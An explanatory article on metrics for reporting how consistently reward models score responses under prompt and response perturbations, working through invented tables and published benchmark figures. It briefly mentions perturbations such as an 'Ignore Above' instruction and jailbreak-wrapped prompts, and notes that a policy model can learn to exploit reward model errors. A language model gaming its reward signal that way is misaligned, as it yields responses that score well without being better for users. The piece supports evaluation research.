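# Metrics for reporting how consistent a reward model is under perturbation

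## What a reward model outputs and what a perturbation test checks

A reward model scores or compares responses to a prompt, standing in for human judgment because training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes responses, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment that supplies rewards in older reinforcement learning, except that developers train the reward model on human preferences. A reward model can also pick the best of many responses with no further training. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score.

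Both uses select for whatever the reward model rates highly. If a particular wording or layout raises the rating, the language model will learn to produce it, whether or not the answers improve. Researchers therefore check whether a reward model's ratings stay consistent under a perturbation, a change to the prompt or the responses that should not change which response is better. They report the outcome as a flip rate, an accuracy drop, a margin shrinkage, a score variance or a rank correlation. The meaning of each metric depends on what the reward model outputs.

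### Scores, grades, choices and orderings

A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into one real number. The number has no fixed range or unit.

A generative reward model judges by producing text, which can take several forms, including a grade. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a pointwise setup in which the model rates a single response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark run on 24 reward model configurations, also asks for a whole number from 1 to 10. Its software searches the output for the number and enters a 5 after three failed attempts, so a 5 in the data can mean either a middling response or an unreadable verdict.

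The grade can also be a word. In another of Zhou and Li's setups, the model answers YES or NO when asked whether a response is good, and the score is a continuous number, the average log-probability the model assigns to YES.

Pairwise models choose between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's book, reprints the judging instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge compares two assistants' answers, gives a brief explanation, and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RRC* how developers turn such choices into training scores by using the probability of the token "A". They find these scores unreliable when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probabilities then often collapse.

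Listwise models rank several responses. Zhou and Li's version takes four responses at once and returns an ordering such as B, D, A, C, which the software converts to 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Repeated pairwise choices can also produce an ordering, but Wang and colleagues point out that the choices may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Scalar scores cannot form such a circle, since real numbers always have an order. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends pointwise models where each candidate needs its own score and pairwise models where relative quality matters more.

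Zhou and Li also include a type they call implicit. A developer trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and then scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the model before that training. The score is again a real number.

### From a margin to a probability

Most scalar reward models learn from pairs. Annotators read two responses to a prompt and mark one as better; it becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one. The margin *m* is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the margin into the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response:

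P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that one item beats another at its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, dividing top and bottom by the winner's strength gives the expression above, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and −1 gives 27%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*m*), which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

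Lambert notes that, as a result, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Because training data commonly pair responses to the same prompt, the constant could also differ from one prompt to the next without changing the training loss. The loss therefore doesn't keep scores under one wording of a prompt at the same level as scores under another wording. Multiplying the scores, however, scales the margins between them and so changes the probabilities.

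The formula also rests on assumptions about the annotators, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. If they followed a normal distribution instead, the same reasoning would give a different curve. A reward model's 73% is therefore calculated from assumptions about how people disagree rather than from a count of annotators.

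### Equal scores or equal order

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one animal too many. A paraphrase of the prompt is "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." A perturbation test runs the reward model on both responses under each version of the prompt and compares the outputs. The original label still applies because the paraphrase has the same meaning, so annotators don't need to label the pair again.

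Software testers call this method metamorphic testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes it as stating how the outputs for related inputs should relate, so that the tester doesn't need a known correct output for every input. For a reward model, that relation could be equal scores, meaning each response keeps roughly the score it had before the perturbation, or equal order, meaning whichever response scored higher before still scores higher afterwards.

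The size of a score change doesn't determine whether the preference changes. Suppose a scalar model gives the two ocean responses 4.0 and 3.0 under the original prompt, and 2.5 and 1.5 under the paraphrase. Both scores fall by 1.5, but the order stays the same. If the scores instead go from 4.0 and 3.9 to 3.9 and 4.0, the preference reverses even though each score changes by only 0.1.

Wu and colleagues start from the requirement that a response get the same score before and after an edit, which they call a standard way to formalise robustness in machine learning. But they mainly measure whether two responses stay in the same order, because few edits leave a text exactly as good as it was. For example, putting quotation marks around a response does not change its meaning, but a reader could fairly mark it down for style. If both responses get quotation marks, both should lose about the same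 amount and keep their order, so only a test of equal scores would count this reasonable deduction as an error.

The choice also fits Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because that is enough to pick out the better one. Wang and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, the difference between two scores should also reflect how much better one response is, because otherwise training treats trivial and large improvements alike.

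Requiring a reward model to keep responses in the same order after a perturbation is fairer than requiring identical scores when the model is used as a judge, but it guarantees little about the model as a training signal. Wu and colleagues describe how GRPO, a common training algorithm, takes a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. A shift that affects every response in the group equally therefore cancels out, but an uneven shift does not, even if it preserves the order. They found that some edits barely lowered accuracy but drastically changed the raw scores, and they suspect that such changes could make training unstable.

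Some perturbation tests can only check whether a score stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that rate one recorded trajectory, shown as a series of images, against a written instruction. With only one item to score, there is no ranking to preserve, so the test measures how much the score changes when the instruction is paraphrased. It also includes a control that any perturbation test on a hosted model needs, in which each model scored the identical input ten times for 300 pairs of recording and instruction. The standard deviation averaged 0.09 across these repeats and 0.52 across paraphrases. The 0.09 is repeat noise, the variation that occurs when the input is unchanged. Without it, a reader could not tell how much of the 0.52 was caused by the paraphrases.

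### Where the edit falls

Editing only the prompt leaves the responses as the annotators saw them. Zhou and Li, for example, write four responses in different styles, a prompt that suits each one, and two paraphrases of every prompt. Wu and colleagues use harsher edits. One encodes the prompt with Rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and includes an explanation of the code. Another, called Ignore Above, puts the chosen response before the prompt and adds an instruction to disregard it. A scalar model reads the prompt and response together, so editing the prompt can change the scores of both responses.

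The quotation-mark argument applies when an edit changes both responses. Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of each response. They also shorten Python programs by renaming variables and stripping spaces, which worsens the style of the good program and the bad one equally. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt edits with response edits. Five of its perturbations add noise to the prompt, such as typing errors or a stray web link, and five restyle the responses, for instance with synonyms or by translation. Across 26 reward models, the response edits lowered the Bradley-Terry probability of the chosen response on chat questions more often and by more than the prompt edits did.

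Editing only one response, or editing each one differently, is a harder test. If a scalar model scores the two responses separately and only one is edited, the whole change in the margin comes from the edited response's score. A pairwise judge evaluates both responses together, so an edit to one may change how it evaluates the other. In one coding test, Wu and colleagues add the comment "# bad" after every line of the chosen program and "# good" after every line of the rejected one. In their original mathematics problems, every chosen response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every rejected one puts it under an "# Answer" heading, so they swap the two formats.

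In these cases the edit does not harm both responses equally, so the argument used for quotation marks does not apply. The order should still hold because one program or solution is correct and the other is not, and a misleading comment should not outweigh that difference. If two responses differ only in tone, the same edit could reasonably determine which one ranks higher.

Any of these tests can also give a misleading result if the edit changes what the prompt asks for. One of Wu and colleagues' perturbations deletes a random word. If it removed "two" from the ocean prompt, the three-animal answer would be good, and a reward model would be right to change its preference. For some kinds of edits, Wu and colleagues discard text that scores below 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Zhou and Li apply a threshold of 0.70 to their paraphrases and also inspected a random fifth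 of their instances by hand. A similarity score can stay high even when an edit changes a small word that decides the task, so some recorded failures may be due to the perturbation rather than the reward model.

### Ten pairs before and after a paraphrase

In the invented data below, two reward models score the same ten pairs, first with the original prompts and then with paraphrased prompts, with the responses unchanged. Model A is a scalar reward model, and its columns show margins. Model B is a generative reward model that grades each response in whole numbers, and its columns show the chosen response's grade minus the rejected one's.

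| Pair | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1 | −1 |

A positive entry means the model scored the response the annotators chose above the one they rejected, and a negative entry means the reverse. A zero is a tie, which is common with whole-number grades and very rare with real-valued scores. The sizes of the entries can't be compared across the two models, because a 1 in B's columns is one step on a grading scale, while a 1.0 in A's is a margin that the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73% preference probability.

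The flip rate is how often a perturbation changes which response the model prefers, and the accuracy drop is how much less often the model agrees with the annotators after the perturbation. Margin shrinkage is how much of the chosen response's lead disappears, which for model A on pair 1 is 0.6 points (3.0 − 2.4). Score variance measures how far one response's score moves across equivalent inputs, and rank correlation measures how much of the order among several responses is preserved.

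## Preference flips and accuracy drop

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model's preference reverses after a perturbation. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The accuracy drop is accuracy before the perturbation minus accuracy after it. Both definitions assume no ties, so they suit real-valued scores but need extra rules for whole-number grades.

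### How flips add up to a drop

A negative flip goes from the correct preference to the wrong one, and a positive flip goes from the wrong preference to the correct one. To see how they produce the accuracy drop, write 1 for each pair the model ranks correctly before the perturbation and 0 for each pair it ranks wrongly. Do the same after the perturbation, then subtract each pair's later number from its earlier one. The result is 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 for a pair that doesn't flip. Averaged over all pairs, the earlier numbers give the accuracy before and the later numbers give the accuracy after, so the average difference is the accuracy drop:

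accuracy drop = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

flip rate = negative flip rate + positive flip rate

The two metrics can differ widely, as they do for Model A, the scalar model with ten invented pairs. Under the original prompts, its margin is positive for pairs 1 to 8, so its accuracy is 80%. The paraphrases turn the margins of pairs 6 and 7 negative and those of pairs 9 and 10 positive. The 20% lost and the 20% gained cancel, so accuracy is still 80% and the drop is 0, even though 4 of the 10 pairs have flipped.

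The two accuracies only set limits on the flip rate. It can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, because only flips change accuracy. It is largest when the model's errors before and after the perturbation fall on entirely different pairs, and then equals the sum of the two error rates (if that sum is no more than 100%). Two accuracies of 80% therefore allow any flip rate from 0 to 40%, and model A is at the top of that range. A model that made the same two errors both times would have identical accuracies and no flips. The range narrows at higher accuracies, so a model with 95% accuracy before and after can't have a flip rate above 10%.

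The flip rate also affects how precisely a test can measure the drop. If the pairs are an independent sample, the standard error of the drop is √((*F* − *D*²) / *n*), where *F* is the flip rate, *D* the drop and *n* the number of pairs. With no drop and 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 2 percentage points at a flip rate of 40% and 0.6 points at 4%. For model A's ten pairs, the standard error is 20 points, so its drop of zero would be weak evidence about other pairs.

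### What labels add

Flips are visible in the reward model's outputs, so a developer can compute the flip rate on pairs that no annotator has labeled, such as fresh responses from a language model in training. The developer needs correct labels only to compute the accuracy drop and to sort flips into negative and positive ones.

Wrong labels don't change the flip rate, but they distort the accuracy drop, because mislabelling a pair makes a negative flip look positive and vice versa. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the errors are unrelated to which pairs flip, the measured drop is on average (1 − 2*e*) times the true drop. With 10% of labels wrong, a true drop of 15 points would appear as 12.

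Without labels, however, the flip rate counts corrected preferences and new errors alike. Pairs 9 and 10 count against model A even though the paraphrases corrected its preferences. A low flip rate also does not show that a model judges well. A model that always prefers the longer response would have a flip rate of zero under any edit that keeps that response longer, whatever its accuracy.

Which metric matters more depends on the use. Someone who publishes one overall benchmark accuracy may care little that model A's errors moved to different pairs. But this should matter to anyone who uses model A to choose which answer a user sees, because the choice depended on the prompt's wording in four cases out of ten.

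Neither metric measures changes that leave the order intact, such as the fall in pair 1's margin from 3.0 to 2.4. Pairs that start with small margins flip most easily, so a set of close comparisons will usually produce a higher flip rate than a set of easy ones.

### Which pairs the denominator includes

A published flip percentage may be calculated over all pairs or only over the pairs the model ranked correctly before the perturbation. The same ten pairs give several different figures for model A.

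| Metric | Calculation for model A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 4 flips / 10 pairs | 40% |
| Negative flip rate | 2 negative flips / 10 pairs | 20% |
| Share of initially correct pairs that flip | 2 negative flips / 8 pairs | 25% |
| Accuracy drop | 80% − 80% | 0 points |
| Relative accuracy drop | (80% − 80%) / 80% | 0% |

A flip rate computed only over initially correct pairs measures how often the perturbation reverses a correct preference. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the figure can mislead unless the initial accuracy is reported with it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports both, and its results for Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, show why both are needed. One kind of alteration reversed 99.4% of the initially correct pairs on TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether a model can tell truthful answers from false ones, and 76.0%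 on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human-labelled conversations.

The model's reversal rate is higher on TruthfulQA than on Anthropic HH, but its initial accuracy was only 14.4% on TruthfulQA, against 53.0% on Anthropic HH. Multiplying each reversal rate by the initial accuracy gives negative flips in about 14% of all TruthfulQA pairs and about 40% of all Anthropic HH pairs, so by this measure the model is less stable on Anthropic HH. The low initial accuracy is the more serious problem on TruthfulQA, since the model preferred the wrong answer in more than 85% of the unaltered pairs.

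When the same paper tests ways to repair reward models, it narrows the set further to pairs that the model ranked correctly in their original form and wrongly after they were altered. By construction, the untreated models therefore score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the altered ones. This is a sensible way to test a repair because every pair has an error to fix, but the 100-point gap doesn't estimate how often the models fail.

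A relative accuracy drop divides the drop by the initial accuracy. Falls from 95% to 85% and from 60% to 50% are both absolute drops of 10 points, but the relative drops are 10.5% and 16.7%. This metric has the same denominator as the share of initially correct pairs that flip, but positive flips still cancel negative ones in the numerator, so model A has a relative drop of 0% even though 25% of its initially correct pairs flip.

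*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) reports a relative drop of this kind, called the percentage drop in win rate. The printed formula uses a score of 1 for a pair the model ranks correctly and 0 for a pair it ranks wrongly. For each pair, it subtracts the score after perturbation from the original score and divides by the original score, then averages the results. A pair the model first ranked correctly therefore contributes 1 if the preference flips and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is undefined for a pair the model first ranked wrongly, because it divides by zero.

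Such pairs are common in their data. Their original reward model has a win rate of 63.28% on 512 test pairs from Anthropic HH, which leaves 188 pairs without a value. The formula could be repaired in at least three ways, and model A shows that the choice matters:

- Leaving out the undefined pairs gives 2 / 8, or 25%.
- Counting each undefined pair as 0 gives 2 / 10, or 20%.
- Averaging the top and bottom of the fraction separately, and dividing afterwards, gives 0%.

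The description "percentage drop in win rate" fits the last calculation best, but the printed formula doesn't settle it.

Pathmanathan and Huang also define a misspecification score, which they describe as the share of test prompts for which an altered response flips the reward model's preference. For altered versions of the chosen response, the formula counts every pair in which that version scores below the rejected response. It does not account for how the model ranked the original pair, so the score includes errors the model made before the edit. At a win rate of 63.28%, an edit that changed nothing would still produce a score of 36.72%. To measure flips, the formula would have to count only pairs the model originally ranked correctly.

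### Average case and worst case

So far each pair has had one perturbed version. With several versions, the results can be averaged, or a pair can count as a failure if any version flips it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* takes the second, stricter approach. It defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if the model ranks the original correctly but at least one meaning-preserving perturbation makes it rank the pair wrongly.

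Suppose the first paraphrase of model A's prompts causes negative flips in pairs 6 and 7, and a second causes them only in pairs 5 and 6. Each paraphrase flips 2 of the 8 initially correct pairs, so the average is 25%. But three pairs (5, 6 and 7) flip under at least one paraphrase, so the worst-case figure is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The gap between the worst-case and average flip rates grows with the number of perturbations tried. If each perturbation had a 5% chance of flipping a given pair, independently of the others, ten perturbations would flip about 40% of pairs at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real perturbations aren't independent, because a pair with a small margin tends to flip under many of them, so the gap would usually grow more slowly. Even so, readers can't interpret a worst-case percentage without knowing how many perturbations the researchers tried and of what kind.

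The definition also covers perturbations that nobody has tried, so failed attempts can't prove that a model is stable on a pair, although a single reversal proves that it is unstable. Any measured rate is therefore a lower bound on instability under this definition, provided the successful perturbations preserved the meaning. Positive flips don't count, because only initially correct pairs can become unstable.

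An average over fixed perturbations suits a reward model that judges ordinary text, where typing errors and rewordings are not aimed at the model. A worst-case rate is closer to what happens when a language model trains against the reward model and learns to exploit its errors. Wu and colleagues did not tailor their perturbations to any particular reward model, and they expect that edits aimed at a specific model would lower its accuracy further.

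### Accuracy drops on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues published reWordBench in March 2025. It applies 28 perturbations, which they call transformations, to RewardBench. This widely used test has 2,985 prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected response. Its four parts are Chat, Chat Hard (conversations where the two responses differ more subtly), Safety, and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and programming.

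The transformations fall into three groups. Controlled ones insert the text into a fixed template, for instance by adding quotation marks, a random web address or a repeated empty phrase such as "and true is true". Naturalistic ones imitate noise that a deployed model might receive, such as paraphrases, typing errors, translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, and letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets. The rest each apply to a single subject. In programming pairs, for example, one transformation appends the rejected program to the chosen one, and vice versa, at a point where the added code never runs. In safety pairs, the transformation wraps the prompt in a jailbreak, which is text used to make chatbots give harmful answers.

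Most of the transformations apply to only some pairs. The naturalistic ones are not used on mathematics or code, and the Python edits apply only to Python programs. Wu and colleagues compute each accuracy drop only on the pairs to which the transformation applies, and they exclude pairs that it failed to change. The accuracies before and after a transformation therefore cover the same pairs, which is necessary for the identity between drops and flips to hold.

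They then average over instances, so a transformation that applies to many pairs gets more weight than one that applies to few. Suppose one transformation lowers accuracy by 5 points on 2,000 pairs and another lowers it by 40 points on 100 pairs. The average drop is 6.7 points over instances, but 22.5 points if each transformation gets equal weight. Both averages are valid, but a reader needs to know which one a paper used to interpret its overall drop.

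Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models. Seven were scalar models, which they call classifiers, with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. These came from the ten highest-ranked on RewardBench on 2 December 2024, after they removed older versions of the same model. The other three were generative models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, the only publicly accessible ones among the top ten of that type. Each generative model received both responses in one prompt, and its preference was the label, "A" or "B", that it gave the higher probability.

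Accuracy fell substantially for both types and for small and large models. The more adversarial transformations usually caused larger drops, but the drops from naturalistic ones were also large. In many cases accuracy fell below 50%. A model that could no longer tell the responses apart would score near 50% by guessing, so an accuracy well below that suggests the edit steered it towards the wrong response.

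When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats of the chosen and rejected solutions in mathematics pairs, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in one case, so the high original score had depended partly on the format. Because the initial accuracy was so high, the share of pairs that flipped from correct to wrong can be narrowed to between 22% and 27%. The lower bound is the minimum drop in accuracy, and the upper bound is the share of pairs the model ranked wrongly after the swap.

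Model rankings also changed. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place among the seven under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues conclude that, if the transformed pairs are the better measure of quality, RewardBench may overstate how good reward models are and may also rank them in the wrong order. Some of the changes at the top may be small, because all seven models came from the upper end of one leaderboard and a one-point lead on the full set is about 30 pairs.

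Wu and colleagues require a model's preference to be the same before and after a transformation. Negative and positive flips both violate this requirement, but they offset each other in the accuracy drop that Wu and colleagues report. The published drops may therefore understate how often the models changed their preferences. The possible understatement is largest where initial accuracy was low, because many wrong preferences could become correct.

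### A smaller drop from a lower start

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to be more consistent. They took HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses to open-ended conversations, and had a language model paraphrase each response. Standard training penalises the squared difference between the reward model's score and the score in the data. To train the regularised model, they added a second penalty equal to 10 times the squared difference between the model's scores for a response and its paraphrase.

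The table shows accuracy before and after the transformations, in per cent, and the drop in percentage points. Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard: before | Standard: after | Standard: drop | Regularised: before | Regularised: after | Regularised: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
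| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

On Chat, the regularised model roughly halves the accuracy drop, from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points come from higher accuracy on the transformed pairs and 3.1 points from lower accuracy on the original benchmark pairs. Reporting only the drop would hide this loss of accuracy on the original pairs.

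The smaller drop is more misleading in the Safety results. Accuracy falls by 5.8 points for the regularised model and 9.2 for the standard one, but the regularised model is less accurate both before the transformations (by 5.7 points) and after them (by 2.2 points). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples.

An accuracy drop should be reported with the accuracies on the original and transformed pairs, because a model that guesses at random also has a drop of about zero. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the benchmark could score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the transformed ones. They treat accuracy on the transformed pairs as the better guide to quality because memorisation affects it less. By that measure, the regularised model does better on every part of the benchmark except Safety.

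Accuracy before and after transformation isn't enough to tell which model changes its preferences more often. If every combination of a pair and a transformation counts as one case, the standard model's flip rate on Chat must lie between 15.3% and 28.1%, and the regularised model's between 7.9% and 26.9%. Because these ranges overlap, only a direct count of flips would show which rate is higher.

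The paraphrase penalty also helped with edits that the model had not trained on. On Chat, the drop fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points under paraphrases and from 15.9 to 8.3 under all other transformations. The extra data alone explains part of this. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, the overall Chat drop was 12.2 points. On Chat Hard, the penalty nearly halved the drop under the other edits but barely changed the drop under paraphrases, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, so the gain there evidently did not come from handling paraphrases better.

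To test whether the improvement mattered in use, Wu and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses, and in a separate test they trained a language model on such choices. A language model judge preferred outputs obtained with the regularised reward model over those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. In a smaller comparison limited to outputs of nearly equal length, it preferred them 52% to 58% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the judge was the same language model that had written the training paraphrases. The regularised model also differed from the standard one in accuracy as well as consistency, so consistency alone may not explain the better outputs.

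### Later use of the benchmark

In June 2025, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues used reWordBench in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* to evaluate Crome, a training method that adds two kinds of artificial response pairs: pairs that differ in a real quality such as factual accuracy, and pairs that are shown with an unrelated question and labeled a tie. Because the benchmark had not been released, they rebuilt it after corresponding with its creators, with 23 transformations instead of 28. Crome's overall accuracy was up to 9.1% higher than that of the methods they compared it with, and it did better on 21 of the 23 transformations.

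They also report a relative drop from RewardBench to reWordBench of 19.78% for Crome and 21.54% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial training pairs. Srivastava and colleagues give average accuracies on both benchmarks for a second version of Crome, which used a different language model to write the added pairs. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages.

| Training method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference in points | Relative drop |
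|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.64 | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.85 | 21.6% |
| Crome | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.25 | 20.3% |

Crome leads RRM by 2.6 points on the original pairs and 3.2 points on the transformed ones, so only 0.6 points of its lead on the transformed pairs come from a smaller drop in accuracy. Crome leads standard training by 7.9 points on the transformed pairs, and the smaller drop accounts for 3.4 of those points. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that Crome is more accurate than RRM on perturbed text than that it is more consistent. The version of Crome that ranked first on RewardBench did not rank first on reWordBench.

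These drops aren't comparable with the ones Wu and colleagues published, because they cover fewer transformations and are averaged differently. Srivastava and colleagues say they follow the original paper in using a macro-average, which gives each group equal weight, but the original paper specifies an average over instances. Their RewardBench figure gives equal weight to the four parts of that benchmark, while their reWordBench figure is an average across transformations. These two averages weight the underlying pairs differently, so part of the drop from one to the other could appear even if no preference had flipped.

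## Score variance and score scales

Score variance is the variance of the scores a single response receives across equivalent versions of the input, usually averaged over many responses. Because it is computed for each response separately, it requires no label or second response, and it detects changes that flip rates and accuracy drops miss. However, a scalar reward model's scores have no fixed zero or range, so a variance of 0.5 may be large for one model and trivial for another.

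### Three ways to measure the movement

Suppose a scalar reward model scores a response 3.0 under the original prompt and 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0 under three paraphrases. The scores average 2.0, and their squared distances from that average are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the score variance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Some software divides by the number of prompt versions minus one, which gives a variance of 0.67 here, so a paper that uses only a few versions should state its divisor.

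Two other measures compare each paraphrase's score with the original's. The mean absolute score change is the average size of the three changes (1, 1 and 2), or 1.33. The mean squared difference is the average of their squares, or 2.0, which is four times the variance of the same scores. It is much larger than the variance because all three paraphrases score below the original. The mean squared difference equals the variance among the paraphrases alone (0.22) plus the square of their average distance from the original (1.78).

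The mean squared difference suits a benchmark, where annotators judged the responses under one particular wording, while variance suits a deployed model, whose users could have typed any of the versions. Squaring also gives more weight to a single large change. Changes of 3, 0 and 0 have the same mean absolute change as 1, 1 and 1, but three times the mean squared difference. None of these measures keeps the direction of the change, so it helps to report the signed average as well. Here it is −1.33, which shows that the paraphrases lower the score on average as well as making it vary.

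With only two versions, any one of the three measures determines the other two. If the scores differ by *d*, the absolute change is *d*, the squared difference is *d*² and the variance is *d*²/4. Wu and colleagues penalize the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score during training, so they are penalizing score variance, up to a constant factor.

### Where the level of a score matters

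Picking the best of several responses to one prompt depends only on how their scores rank. The level of a score matters when someone compares it with something outside that group, such as a cut-off, the score of a response to another prompt, or a target value.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* measures whether paraphrasing an instruction moves a reward model's score across a cut-off. The models score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 counts as failure, 4 or 5 as success, and 3 as neither. The score crossing rate is the share of recordings that receive both a failure score and a success score across the paraphrased instructions. The benchmark's flip rate is the share of paraphrases whose verdict differs from the one under the original instruction. It concerns the verdict on one recording rather than a preference between two responses.

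On paraphrases that only swapped in synonyms, GPT-5.1 had a crossing rate of 15% and a flip rate of 4%. On paraphrases that restated an action as a goal, or a goal as an action, the rates were 30% and 10%. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained to score robot recordings, had rates of 9% and 4.5% on these harder paraphrases. The crossing rate is higher because it counts a set of paraphrases if there is even one contradiction in it. Score variance can't replace either rate. Scores that alternate between 2 and 4 have the same variance as scores that alternate between 3 and 5, but only those between 2 and 4 cross from failure to success.

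*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, so a developer who wants a cut-off for blocking unsafe answers or routing requests by confidence must add a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. If the developer fits that step using one prompt style, and another style lowers all scores by a point, the probabilities will be wrong even though every preference is unchanged.

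Filtering a dataset raises the same problem, because it compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30% (454 responses). They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This can't change the order of responses within a prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the responses kept and lowered the kept set's average human rating for helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A change in the level of a prompt's scores can therefore alter which data a developer keeps while pairwise accuracy stays the same. These figures don't estimate the damage from a paraphrase, because the subtraction was deliberate.

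Score levels also matter when a developer trains a model to reproduce human grades, because a one-point shift is then a one-point error. In reinforcement learning, whether levels matter depends on the algorithm. GRPO compares each score with the average for the same prompt, so a shift shared by all the responses to that prompt cancels out. An algorithm that compared each score with an average over many prompts would treat the same shift as a change in response quality.

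### Shifts and multiplication

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why such shifts can arise. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and add a constant *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt:

σ([*r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, *y*₂) + *c*(*x*)]) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a constant added to every response's score for a prompt cancels out. Statisticians who fit the formula to a fixed list of items add a rule that fixes the constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. Reward model training usually has no such rule for each prompt, so a reworded prompt can have a different constant, which raises the score variance without changing how the responses are ranked.

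Sun and colleagues note that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would tie the prompts' constants to one another. Even when training leaves a prompt's constant free, it may still be meaningful. Three of the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested had learned from pairwise preferences, and one of these lost the most when they subtracted the prompt averages. Its scores evidently held some information about which prompts had better answers, and a rewording that changes the constant could destroy that information.

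A researcher can separate a shared shift from a change that affects the ranking. If a perturbation changes the scores of two responses by *d*₁ and *d*₂, then:

(*d*₁² + *d*₂²) / 2 = ((*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2)² + ((*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2)²

The left side is the mean squared difference. On the right, the first term comes from the shared shift and the second from the change in the margin. When the scores of the two ocean responses went from 4.0 and 3.0 to 2.5 and 1.5, the mean squared difference was 2.25, all from the shared shift. When they went from 4.0 and 3.9 to 3.9 and 4.0, it was 0.01, all from the change in the margin, yet the preference reversed. The mean squared difference was therefore 225 times larger for the change that preserved the ranking. The second term is the relevant one for someone who uses the model only to rank, while someone who filters across prompts needs the total.

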